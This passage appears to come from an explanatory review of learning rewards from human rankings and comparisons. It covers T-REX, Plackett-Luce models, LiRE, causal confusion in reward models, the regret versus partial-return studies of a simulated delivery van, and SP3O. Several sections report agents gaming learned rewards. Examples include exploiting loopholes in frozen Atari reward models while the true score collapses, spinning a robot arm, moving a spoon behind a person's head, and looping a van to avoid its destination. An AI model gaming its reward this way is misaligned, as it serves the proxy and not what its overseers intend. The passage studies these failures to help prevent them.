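| Cheetah | 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 199.1 |
| Cheetah | 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 199.1 |
| Cheetah | 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 199.1 |
| Hopper | 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper | 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper | 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 15.9 |
| Ant | 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 182.2 |
| Ant | 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 182.2 |

The agents beat the best recording in seven of the eight settings. The exception was the ant with 40 recordings. The learned reward followed the true reward less closely for the ant than for the other robots. The agents also received the benchmark's penalty for large motor forces, but this penalty alone does not make a robot run.

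Brown and colleagues then ranked the same recordings by when the learning agent produced them, assuming that later attempts are better. The new agents again beat the best recording in the same seven settings. Nobody has to judge the recordings, but the method works only if the agent in them was improving at the right task.

The researchers used 12 recordings for each Atari game. In one test, they ranked the recordings by true score. In another, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, compared the recordings in pairs. The researchers collected six answers per pair and took the majority answer. They then dropped ties and pairs that most workers were unsure about, which left 54 to 59 of the 66 pairs.

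| Game | Best recording | Agent, ranking by true score | Correct crowd comparisons | Agent, crowd comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 3 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Qbert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

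The agents beat the best recording in seven of eight games with the true ranking and in five with the crowd's comparisons. Each agent's score is the best of three training runs, so it overstates how well the method typically does. The accuracy of the crowd's answers was a poor guide to the outcome. The agent did well at Beam Rider with 37% of the comparisons wrong but failed at Pong with 20% wrong. In a separate test on the hopper, the method still worked with up to about 15% of the pairs wrong.

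The highest score, on Qbert, is also the weakest evidence of good extrapolation, because the learned reward followed the true score poorly. The agent nevertheless found a repeatable trick, not shown in any recording, that lures an enemy off the edge of the board. The agent scored nothing on Hero, which has a maze and several goals to balance. The results were similar when Brown and colleagues used recordings of human novices, ranked by true score. The agents beat the best novice in Qbert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball but not in the maze games Ms. Pac-Man and Montezuma's Revenge.

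### Rankings of three or more

T-REX splits its ranking into pairs, but one can also model a whole ranking at once. The usual formula is the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The labeller first picks the best of all the recordings, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each choice, the probability of picking a recording is the exponential of its summed reward, divided by the sum of the exponentials for all recordings still available. For K recordings in order from best to worst, with summed rewards R₁ to R_K, the probability of the ranking is

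P = ∏ᵢ exp(Rᵢ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rᵢ₊₁) + … + exp(R_K)).

With two recordings, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose three recordings, A, B and C, have sums of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The probability that the labeller picks A first is 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.67. Once A is removed, the probability of picking B is 2.72 / 3.72 = 0.73. The probability of the ranking A, B, C is 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49.

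| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.49 |
| A, C, B | 0.18 |
| B, A, C | 0.22 |
| B, C, A | 0.03 |
| C, A, B | 0.07 |
| C, B, A | 0.02 |

Splitting the ranking A, B, C into pairs gives Bradley-Terry probabilities of 0.73 for A over B, 0.73 for B over C and 0.88 for A over C. Their product is 0.47, slightly less than 0.49, because multiplying them treats the three answers as independent. This leaves a probability of about 0.13 for circular answers, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which are impossible in a ranking.

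The 66 pairs from 12 ranked recordings (12 × 11 / 2) carry less information than 66 separate comparisons, because most of them follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. Twelve recordings can be ordered in 479,001,600 ways, so a ranking carries at most log₂ 479,001,600, or 28.8 bits, while 66 unrelated yes-or-no answers could carry 66. A single mistake can also affect many pairs. If a labeller mistakenly puts the worst recording at the top, 11 pairs are wrong. The thousands of clip pairs in T-REX add no human judgement, because their labels all come from the same ranking.

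Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed how the dependence affects accuracy. They compared fitting the Plackett-Luce model to whole rankings with splitting the rankings into pairs, as OpenAI did for its language model InstructGPT. Both methods approach the true reward as the number of rankings grows, but with many rankings, fitting whole rankings gives a smaller random error. The proof assumes that people rank according to the Plackett-Luce model and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The researchers consider only short rankings, citing advice to ask people about no more than seven items at a time.

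### Building a ranking from simple comparisons

A labeller can build a ranked list from ordinary comparisons, which is easier than ranking a long list in one go. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) use this approach in their method LiRE, described in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. The labeller compares each new clip with one in the middle of the list, then with one in the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on until the new clip's place is found. Clips judged equally good share a place. Ranking 12 clips this way takes at most 33 comparisons and shows how the clips in all 66 possible pairs compare.

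In tests of LiRE, each comparison produced about 11 labelled pairs on average, but the clips were less varied. With 500 comparisons, LiRE covered about 240 different clips, while separate pairs would have covered 1,000.

The researchers tested LiRE on eight simulated robot-arm tasks, with a synthetic labeller and 500 comparisons per task. They also replaced the Bradley-Terry formula with a linear version,

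P = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂),

in which all rewards must be positive. Averaging their success rates over the eight tasks separates the two changes:

| | Separate pairs | Ranked lists |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry formula | 40% | 46% |
| Linear formula | 54% | 75% |

With the usual Bradley-Terry formula, ranked lists brought only a small gain at first. When the researchers trained the reward models for much longer, the averages with this formula rose to 57% for separate pairs and 75% for ranked lists, so the advantage of ranked lists doesn't depend on the new formula. Choi and colleagues attribute this advantage to the chains in a list. If one clip ranks above a second and the second ranks above a third, the model can infer that the gap between the first and the third is the largest, which it can rarely infer from separate pairs.

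With the linear formula, adding the same constant to both sums now changes the probability. Sums of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.67, and adding 1 to both lowers it to 0.6. Multiplying both sums by the same number no longer changes the probability, so comparisons leave the scale of the sums undetermined.

Choi and colleagues also tried a loss based on the Plackett-Luce model instead of one based on pairs, and the average fell from 75% to 67%. This doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues, because the loss used only each clip's probability of coming first and relied on made-up, evenly spaced scores for the places in the list. The result suggests that the benefit comes mostly from having a list, however one fits the model to it.

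The only human labeller in the study was one of the researchers, who made 200 comparisons per method on one button-pressing task. With the Bradley-Terry formula, the agent succeeded 38% of the time with separate pairs and 78% with ranked lists. When many labellers are available, building a list takes longer than comparing separate pairs, because each comparison depends on the answer to the one before.

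### What happens when the labels stop

A ranking covers only the behaviour in the recordings, but the agent's behaviour changes as it learns. When Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained reward models only on comparisons from the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it played endless rallies. Early clips mostly show the agent missing the ball, so the reward model learns from them that missing is bad but learns much less about how to score.

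T-REX had a similar problem with Pong. Its reward model overfitted the poor recordings and gave higher totals to long games without a clear winner. This may be partly because Brown and colleagues squeezed the rewards into the range from 0 to 1 to control their size, so every extra step of play added to the total.

Ibarz and colleagues directly tested what happens when the reward model stops learning. They froze reward models from their most successful Atari runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than agents whose reward model had kept learning, although one would expect a finished reward model to make learning easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward climbed while the game score collapsed, because the agents had found loopholes in the reward model.

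The researchers attribute these loopholes to poorly timed rewards. Their reward models were less accurate over short stretches of play than over long ones, so they could give rewards at slightly the wrong moment. An agent can exploit this by repeating whatever comes just before a success without completing it. No labeller is watching, so nobody is deceived, unlike when agents learn behaviour that misleads the people who judge them.

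### Accurate reward models that produce bad behaviour

Testing a reward model on rankings it hasn't seen is a natural safeguard that can fail badly, as Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained reward models under favourable conditions, with error-free synthetic labels, all the information needed to work out the true reward, and 52,326 comparisons per task, which is every pair from 324 recordings. They then tested the models on 1,770 pairs from 60 other recordings.

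| Task | Unseen pairs predicted correctly | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target with a two-jointed arm | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person with a spoon | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch on a person's arm | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The bad policies earned more of the learned reward than the good ones did (45.0 compared with 3.4 on the reaching task), so the learning algorithm did not cause the failure.

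The cause is features that merely accompany success in the recordings. In the feeding task, the robot nearly always approached the mouth from the front. Let d be the spoon's position relative to the mouth in centimetres, negative in front of the face and positive behind it. The robot should keep the spoon close to the mouth in either direction, so this part of the reward should be −|d|. In front of the face, d and −|d| are equal, so a model that rewards d makes the same predictions there as one that rewards −|d|. But at 20 centimetres behind the mouth, the correct value is −20, and the model that learned to reward d gives +20. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

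The trained reaching arm folded up and spun instead of reaching for the target because the reward model counted rotation speed, which should have been irrelevant. Faster rotation correlated slightly with higher reward in the recordings, so the model gave speed a small positive weight. If that weight is 0.1 and the recorded speeds go up to 5, speed adds at most 0.5 to the reward and hardly affects any prediction. But an agent that spins at a speed of 100 gets 10 from it, which can outweigh the rest of the reward.

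If a reward model learns from coincidences in its training recordings, testing it on unseen recordings from the same source cannot reveal the error, because they contain the same coincidences. Tien and colleagues made all their recordings by mixing random actions into an expert's behaviour, and few if any ended with the spoon behind the person's head. When they added labelling errors, some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on unseen pairs led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5%.

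T-REX succeeds and these reward models fail for the same reason, which is that the network continues a trend beyond its data. This works for a running robot because the trend is in forward speed, and the labeller wants more of it. The spoon's trend is right only until the spoon reaches the mouth. Tien and colleagues' results on the cheetah fit this explanation. With 52,326 comparisons, the cheetah reward model correctly gave more reward to the good policy, and they attribute this to a true reward that depends almost entirely on forward speed.

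Removing irrelevant information from the model's input helps on some tasks but not others. The reaching arm improved drastically when the researchers removed joint angles and rotation speeds. The feeding robot did not improve, because the model was misusing the spoon's position, which is relevant to the task. On the scratching task, nothing helped until the researchers added an input showing whether the robot had just performed a proper scratch, which amounts to writing part of the reward by hand.

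Similar confusion can occur even when the reward is correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always on the right. Agents trained on it can learn to run to the right instead of getting the coin.

### Fresh labels and what they cost

The standard remedy is to keep collecting labels on new behaviour, as in 2017, so that labellers see each exploit and can rank it low. A few comparisons between a spoon at the mouth and a spoon behind the head would contradict the model that rewards d. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models. When labelling continued, the score sometimes fell while the predicted reward rose, but it later recovered.

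This protection takes more work than a single ranking. Ibarz and colleagues used up to 6,800 comparisons per game and assume a rate of 750 per hour, so labelling for one agent takes up to about nine hours. The labelling also has to follow the training schedule. Their contractors labelled new clips about every six hours, or more than 40 sessions over about ten days for a full run. T-REX needs at most 66 comparisons, all before training starts. It still scored higher on three of the seven games that both studies used, although it started from far worse recordings.

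Fresh labels don't help if the labeller rewards the wrong thing. In Montezuma's Revenge, Ibarz and colleagues' labeller marked down clips in which the character died, although dying doesn't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. Fresh labels also don't always fix the confusion that Tien and colleagues describe. In a preliminary test, they took ten recordings from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the old ones, updated the reward model and the policy, and repeated this 50 times. The reward model still predicted unseen comparisons well, but the agent still behaved poorly. They don't explain why this result differs from the one on Atari.

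Another option is to keep the agent close to the behaviour in the recordings. Zhu and colleagues give a mathematical reason for this. Reward estimates are uncertain for actions that are rare in the data, so an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high by chance. They construct a four-action problem in which such an agent falls short of the best possible result by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has. If the agent instead uses a cautious estimate, at the low end of what the data allow, its shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

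Caution has been harder to apply to neural networks. When Tien and colleagues penalised their agent for behaving unlike the recordings, it exploited the penalty term as well and did even worse. A cautious agent also gives up the main attraction of T-REX, which is the ability to outperform every recording.

Many algorithms that learn policies from stored recordings are cautious by design, which can hide a bad reward model. Choi and colleagues point out that these algorithms do well on a popular benchmark even with random or reversed rewards. They therefore built new test data on which wrong rewards lead to failure. For example, in a task where a robot arm had to close a box, agents succeeded 93% of the time with the true reward and less than 1% with a random one. Without such a check, claims about learning from a fixed ranking have little support.

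Recent work on stored recordings has mainly reduced the number of comparisons needed. For example, the 2026 method by Luu and colleagues predicts thousands of answers from ten real ones. Predicted answers cannot add behaviour that the recordings lack, so they do not solve the spoon problem.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward as a list of weights on known features. Each comparison rules out the weightings that would put the two recordings in the wrong order, and the volume of weightings left over measures how ambiguous the reward still is. Demonstrations reduced this volume the most when there were five answers for each kind of feedback, because each demonstration implies many comparisons, but comparisons reduced it the most when answers were unlimited.

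Larian and colleagues also prove that some ambiguity can remain after unlimited feedback if all of it comes from one environment. Suppose the shortest route through a building is also always the safest. Comparing routes in that building can't show whether the labeller cares about distance or safety, but comparing routes in a second building with a dangerous shortcut can. They therefore choose the environments first and then the questions to ask in each. With the same amount of feedback, their agents did much better in new environments than agents taught with evenly spread questions. Their analysis assumes that answers contain no errors and that somebody has already listed the right features.

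## The delivery-van study: what people judge when they compare clips

Collecting more comparisons doesn't help much if the preference model misdescribes how people choose. Most researchers who use the Bradley-Terry formula assume that people tend to prefer the clip with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within it. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed instead that people judge how good the decisions in a clip are, and tested both ideas by having people compare short routes of a simulated delivery van.

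### Partial return and regret

One example is a pair of clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall, but the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car is about to crash but escapes with a scrape. Most people would probably prefer the second clip. But the first has the higher partial return, because nothing bad happens before it ends, while the scrape lowers the return of the second.

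Regret measures how much the decisions in a clip worsen the outlook. Let V be the *value* of a situation, meaning the total reward that the best possible policy would still collect from there. If chance plays no role, a clip's regret is

regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end)).

V(start) is the most the agent could have earned from the beginning of the clip, and the bracketed term is the most it can still end up with, given what it did in the clip. Regret is zero if every decision was the best possible, and positive otherwise.

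Suppose a crash has a reward of −100, a scrape has a reward of −5, and nothing else affects the reward. The speeding car can no longer stop by the time its clip ends, and a scrape was the best possible outcome for the other car.

| Clip | V(start) | Partial return | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car speeds towards the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Car escapes with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

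Both preference models use the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. The partial return model applies it to the difference between the clips' partial returns. Under the regret model, the probability that the labeller prefers clip 1 is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret₂ − regret₁))).

The regret of clip 2 comes first because lower regret is better. If clip 1 shows the speeding car, the partial return model predicts that people prefer it 99% of the time, and the regret model predicts that they almost never do.

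The models can also disagree about ordinary clips. Suppose a van receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its destination, which is five steps away. In the first clip it drives two steps closer, and in the second it drives two steps further away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either. The regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for driving closer and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for driving away, so the regret model predicts a 98% chance that people choose the first clip. The partial return model has the same problem in chess and football, where the reward comes at the end and most clips from the middle of a game have equal partial returns.

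The two models predict the same rankings if both clips start in the same situation and run to the end of the task, again provided that chance plays no role. V(start) then cancels and V(end) is zero.

Where chance matters, Knox and colleagues define regret by the decision and not by its result. Let Q be the total reward to expect from taking an action in a situation and acting as well as possible afterwards. The regret of a clip is then the sum, over its steps, of

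V(situation) − Q(situation, action).

Buying a lottery ticket has positive regret under this formula, even in a clip where the ticket wins. Q − V is the *optimal advantage* of an action, and it is never positive because it compares the action with the best one available. COACH instead compares the action with what the agent usually does.

### Fifty people and a van

The van drives on a grid of 10 by 10 cells and moves one cell at a time.

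| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching the destination (ends the run) | +50 |
| Hitting a sheep (ends the run) | −50 |
| Moving on ordinary road | −1 |
| Moving on brick | −2 |
| Coin in the cell | +1 extra |
| Roadblock in the cell | −1 extra |

Participants learned these rewards as amounts of money, partly by driving the van on practice maps. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips, and could also answer "same" or "can't tell". The researchers designed the task so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to find the best route from most cells. This makes the test harder for the regret model, which assumes that people can tell the best decisions from the rest.

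The researchers recruited 143 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They dropped 58 who scored poorly on questions about the rules, and another 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 gave 1,812 usable comparisons. Both preference models predict that people avoid the sheep, so the second filter shouldn't favour either model. But the results describe only the attentive third of the people recruited.

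Because the researchers had set the rewards themselves, they could calculate the partial return and the regret of every clip and check which better predicted the answers. They measured this with cross-entropy loss on answers they had not used to fit the scale of the rewards. The last column converts each average loss back into a probability.

| Preference model | Average loss | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
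|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 56% |
| Weighted mix | 0.55 | 58% |

Regret predicts the answers better than partial return, but neither predicts them well. Part of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because an answer of "same" has a loss of at least 0.69 under any of these models. Assuming that a constant share of answers is random, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017, made no difference.

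The weighted mix gives each of the three parts of the regret formula its own weight, which the researchers fitted to people's answers. It shows where people departed from both models.

| | V(start) | Partial return | V(end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return model | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Regret model | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted to people's answers | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

People gave almost as much weight to where a clip ended as to what happened in it. They adjusted for a good or bad start only about half as much as the regret model predicts, so they partly blamed a van for starting in a bad place.

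The gap between 0.62 and 0.57 depends on the test. Knox and colleagues chose many pairs on which the two models disagree. This separates the models efficiently but exaggerates how often the choice between them matters for ordinary clips. They also told participants that the goal was to maximise the van's financial result, which may have encouraged people to think beyond the end of the clip. The 2017 instructions, by contrast, told labellers to judge only events in the clip, which amounts to asking for partial return. Even so, the Enduro labellers favoured mere progress towards passing a car, as expected if people also consider what comes next.

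### The policies learned from the answers

To test whether the better fit leads to better behaviour, the researchers randomly divided the comparisons into groups of equal size and learned a reward from each group, once with each preference model. They then calculated the best policy for each learned reward and measured how much true reward it earned, on a scale where a policy that moves at random scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 1. They counted anything above 0.9 as near-optimal.

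With about 180 comparisons or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, although the regret model nearly always did slightly better. With groups of about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. On this task, the main benefit of the regret model was that it needed fewer comparisons.

Partial return did this well only after a second round of comparisons. With the first round alone, it produced policies worse than random driving, while regret produced near-optimal ones. The researchers collected the second round solely to improve the results for partial return, and used both rounds for both models.

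They also compared the models on 100 randomly generated maps with synthetic labellers. Each model learned from answers generated by that same model, so its assumption about how the labeller chose was correct. With 30 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal policies on 83 maps and the partial return model on 73. With 3,000 comparisons, the numbers were 96 and 91. Answers based on regret therefore seem to be more informative, whether or not people naturally give them.

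### What partial return cannot recover

Knox and colleagues call a preference model *identifiable* if a complete, unlimited set of answers that follow it is always enough to determine a reward with the same best policies as the true one. They proved that the regret model is identifiable. A clip has zero regret, the lowest possible, exactly when every decision in it is optimal, so the best actions in every situation can be worked out from the answers. The partial return model is not identifiable in several cases.

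In one case, an agent can play safe and get 0, or gamble on an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. If the prize is 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 10 = 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If the prize is 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average, so the agent should play safe. Suppose a labeller compares clips of the three outcomes and never makes a mistake.

| Prize | Best action | Ranking by partial return | Ranking by regret |
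|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Gamble | Win, safe, lose | Win and lose tied, then safe |
| 9 | Play safe | Win, safe, lose | Safe, then win and lose tied |

Labellers who judge clips by partial return give the same answers for both prizes, so no number of answers can show whether the agent should gamble. Their answers differ between the prizes if they judge by regret, because they then rank the agent's decision and ignore luck.

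In theory, labellers' mistakes can reveal the size of a prize even if they judge clips by partial return. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a labeller would prefer the safe outcome to a prize of 11 about once in 60,000 comparisons, and to a prize of 9 about once in 8,100. But inferring the prize's size from the error rate works only if errors follow the formula exactly, and real errors also come from lapses of attention, which are unrelated to the size of the prize.

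The same problem can arise in a task with no randomness. Suppose a shortcut gives a reward of −2 in a single step, while a detour takes two steps. If each step of the detour gives −0.5, the detour is better, with a total of −1. If each gives −1.5, the shortcut is better, because the detour totals −3. An error-free labeller who compares single steps by partial return prefers a detour step to the shortcut in both cases. Two-step clips would remove the problem in this example, but Knox and colleagues show that a similar example exists for any fixed clip length.

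When clips are equally long, comparisons under the partial return model cannot reveal whether a constant has been added to the reward at every step. This ambiguity causes the most practical trouble. Suppose the van should reach its destination quickly, so it receives a reward of -1 per step. Adding 2 to every step makes the reward +1, and the best policy is then to drive around forever without arriving. A reward model fitted with partial return could learn either reward, since both match the answers equally well.

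The regret model makes different predictions for these rewards. Suppose a run lasts at most 100 steps and the van starts next to its destination. Under the shifted reward, driving in at once earns 1, while avoiding the destination earns 100, so driving in has a regret of 99. The regret model would predict that people almost always prefer vans that avoid the destination, and people's answers would contradict this.

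This also explains why the second round of labelling helped. It included pairs in which one van finished its run earlier than the other. These pairs work like clips of different lengths, so they provide information about the constant. Knox and colleagues suspect that researchers often make all runs equally long, as Christiano and colleagues did, partly because partial return does so badly when lengths vary.

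The discount factor sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. Comparisons of one-step clips can't reveal it either, because it doesn't affect the partial return of a single step. Chatbots were the main example of this in 2022, because labellers compared single replies.

### Objections to regret

The regret model assumes that labellers recognise the best behaviour when they see it. This assumption is reasonable when people can see the whole map and know every price, but less so for a robot arm whose best movement nobody knows. It is also hard to reconcile with the hope that the agent will become better at the task than its labellers.

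Regret is also hard to calculate during training. V and Q depend on the reward that the program is still learning, so each change to the reward would in principle require solving the whole task again. Knox and colleagues approximated V and Q instead. They generated random rewards in advance and calculated the best policy for each, which gave 70 policies for the van. They then estimated V and Q from whichever policy did best under the current reward. This worked for a reward with six weights, although the loss sometimes rose suddenly during training. They didn't test it with neural networks.

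All the human evidence comes from this one grid world, with three-move clips and known rewards. It shows that the partial return model can be wrong about how people compare clips, but it doesn't show how wrong the model is for videos of robots.

### Changing how people answer

Instead of looking for the model that fits people best, one can ask people to follow the model that the learning algorithm assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this in the van world in three ways:

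- They displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to it. This is possible only if somebody already knows the reward, so it tests how far people can be influenced at all.
- They taught people to calculate one of the two quantities, let them practise with corrections, and then asked for it by a plain name, such as the "score so far" for partial return.
- They changed only the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", some people read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which suggests partial return, and others read "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which suggests regret.

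The table gives the share of answers that agreed with the intended model, without and with each change.

| Change | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same task | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new task | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

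Showing people the quantity and training them on the same task both worked for either model. Rewording the question had a clear effect only towards partial return. In every row, the judgements of people who received no intervention agreed more with regret than with partial return, which supports the 2022 finding.

People trained on the van then compared routes for a spaceship in a new task with different rewards. Training in partial return still affected their answers, but training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people were tired after learning to calculate regret and then learning a second set of rules. The regret group rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 1.2 for the partial return group. Training in regret also had less room to increase agreement, because untrained people already agreed with regret 73% of the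 time.

People found the regret rule more sensible even though it was harder to apply. Those trained to compare the van clips by partial return rated their agreement with that rule at 4.2 out of 7, while those trained to use regret rated theirs at 6.3. A labeller who adds up rewards as instructed may therefore be suppressing a judgement about where the behaviour is heading.

When people's answers agreed more closely with a preference model, the learned rewards were usually better. Training in partial return on the van task was an exception. The answers followed partial return much more closely, yet near-optimal policies were comparatively rare. The researchers attribute this to the identifiability problem, in which the answers lack information about the added constant no matter how consistently people give them.

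They also reworded the question in a world where tunnels move the van to a random place, so good decisions can end badly. A question about decision-making did not produce a significant shift towards regret. Asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to draw attention to where the van ended up, but it shifted answers significantly towards regret instead.

These numbers are less certain than they look because the statistical tests treat each answer, rather than each person, as an independent observation. Each group had only nine or ten people, who gave about 50 answers each, except in the test that displayed the quantities, which had about 40 people per group. The habits of a few people could therefore account for some of the differences. They are unlikely to explain the large effects of displaying a quantity, but they could explain the effect of the reworded question.

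### Why the wrong assumption often works

Reward models based on partial return have taught many agents successfully, which is surprising if people answer by regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. Both preference models add up one number per step and put the difference between the sums into the logistic function. If people answer by regret, the numbers that best fit their answers are the optimal advantages of the actions. The neural network therefore learns these advantages, and researchers mistake them for rewards.

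The mistake is often harmless. For the van that receives a reward of −1 per step, moving closer to the destination has an optimal advantage of 0, standing still has −1 and moving away has −2. If an agent receives these numbers as rewards, its highest possible total is 0, which it gets only by taking the best action every time, so the best policies stay the same. Learning can also become easier, because the agent finds out at every step whether its action was right. In simulated grid worlds, agents needed less practice with these numbers than with the true reward.

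The added constant can still spoil the result. If all the learned numbers are 1.5 too high, moving closer earns 1.5 and moving away earns −0.5. The van then gains 1 each time it drives one step forward and one step back, so it keeps doing this and never arrives. In 1,080 runs on small grids, Knox and colleagues compared agents that treated the learned numbers as rewards with agents that took the action with the highest number. The results differed in 75 runs. In 73 of these, one could predict which agent would do better from whether driving in circles earned a positive total and whether the best policy finishes the task.

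They partly fix this by extending clips past the end of a run with extra zero-reward steps. This gives the numbers a fixed reference point and brings the constant closer to its correct value, but doesn't fully correct it.

Taking the action with the highest number avoids the problem, because adding a constant to every action's number doesn't change which is highest. It also removes the need for reinforcement learning after the comparisons. But it is right only if people answer by regret. If they answer by partial return, an agent that always takes the highest number will choose immediate rewards and ignore the consequences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mention a related 2023 method, contrastive preference learning, which uses the regret model to learn a policy directly from comparisons, so it doesn't need to recalculate V for every new reward.

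### When the labeller is wrong about the world

Regret also assumes that people know how the environment works. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) shows how this assumption can cause errors, using the example of a robot that should reach a treasure quickly. In one clip the robot moves to the left edge of a grid, and in the other it takes two steps towards the treasure. A labeller who wrongly believes that the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right, next to the treasure, will prefer the first clip. If the learning program uses the correct rules of movement and is built to assume that the labeller knows them, it will infer that the left edge is itself rewarding.

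Their alternative is the *bootstrapped return*,

score = partial return + V̂(end),

where V̂ is what the labeller expects to happen after the clip, whether or not this is correct. The program learns both the reward and V̂ from the comparisons. The preference for the left edge then appears as a high V̂ there, and the program can discard V̂ and keep the reward. It can separate the two because V̂ cancels when both clips end in the same place, so the answer then depends only on the rewards.

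Marklund and Van Roy worked out which combinations recover the labeller's goal from unlimited comparisons, if the program itself knows how the environment works.

| People answer by | Program assumes partial return | Program assumes regret | Program assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct |
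| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The bootstrapped return is the safest choice in this table, but it needs many comparisons. In a simulation on a grid of 5 by 5 cells, two synthetic labellers had the same goal, but one judged clips as if the robot could pass through the walls and reappear on the other side. The program learned nearly the same reward from both. When the two clips in each pair ended in different places, it took about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is eight times as many as Knox and colleagues collected for the van, even though the simulated grid was a quarter of the size of the van's. Learning was faster when all clips ended in the same place.

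Their proof also concerns behaviour that continues forever, where an added constant makes no difference, so it doesn't solve the problem of the van that avoids its destination.

No people took part in these tests. As evidence that people do consider the future, Marklund and Van Roy cite the 2017 finding that reward models also reward behaviour that usually comes before success. But Christiano and colleagues offered this to explain results with synthetic labellers, which only added up the rewards in each clip. The van study is better evidence. Its fitted weight on V(start) was −0.53, about halfway between the weights of 0 in the bootstrapped return and −1 in regret. When Knox and colleagues tested the bootstrapped return with the correct V, the rewards it learned were no better than those learned with regret, and sometimes worse. However, they had taught their participants the rules and removed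 those who misunderstood them, so the study provides little evidence about labellers with false beliefs.

### Learning without a reward model

One can also skip the reward model, but not the assumption about how people choose. In *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026), comparisons of clips train the policy directly. The method repeats the following steps:

1. The current policy produces a set of rollouts, and software cuts them into clips.
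2. Labellers compare pairs of clips, several times for each pair.
3. The program turns the share of votes for each clip into an estimated difference in quality. If 36 of 50 answers favour clip 1, for example, the difference is ln(0.72 / 0.28), or about 0.94.
4. The program makes the actions in the better clip more likely and those in the worse clip less likely, in proportion to this difference, and limits how far the policy can change at once.

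Step 3 reverses the logistic function, so it needs a preference model. Assmus and colleagues assume that people add the rewards in a clip to an estimate of what the agent will earn afterwards if it keeps following its current policy. Under this model, labellers only have to imagine the agent carrying on as they have just seen it, whereas judging regret would require them to know the best possible behaviour.

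The assumption also affects how long clips should be. Judgements of short clips depend heavily on the labeller's guess about the future, which may be wrong. With longer clips the guess matters less, but people can judge fewer of them in the same viewing time, so chance has a larger effect. In tests on a simulated cheetah, the best clip length increased with the total footage the labeller could watch.

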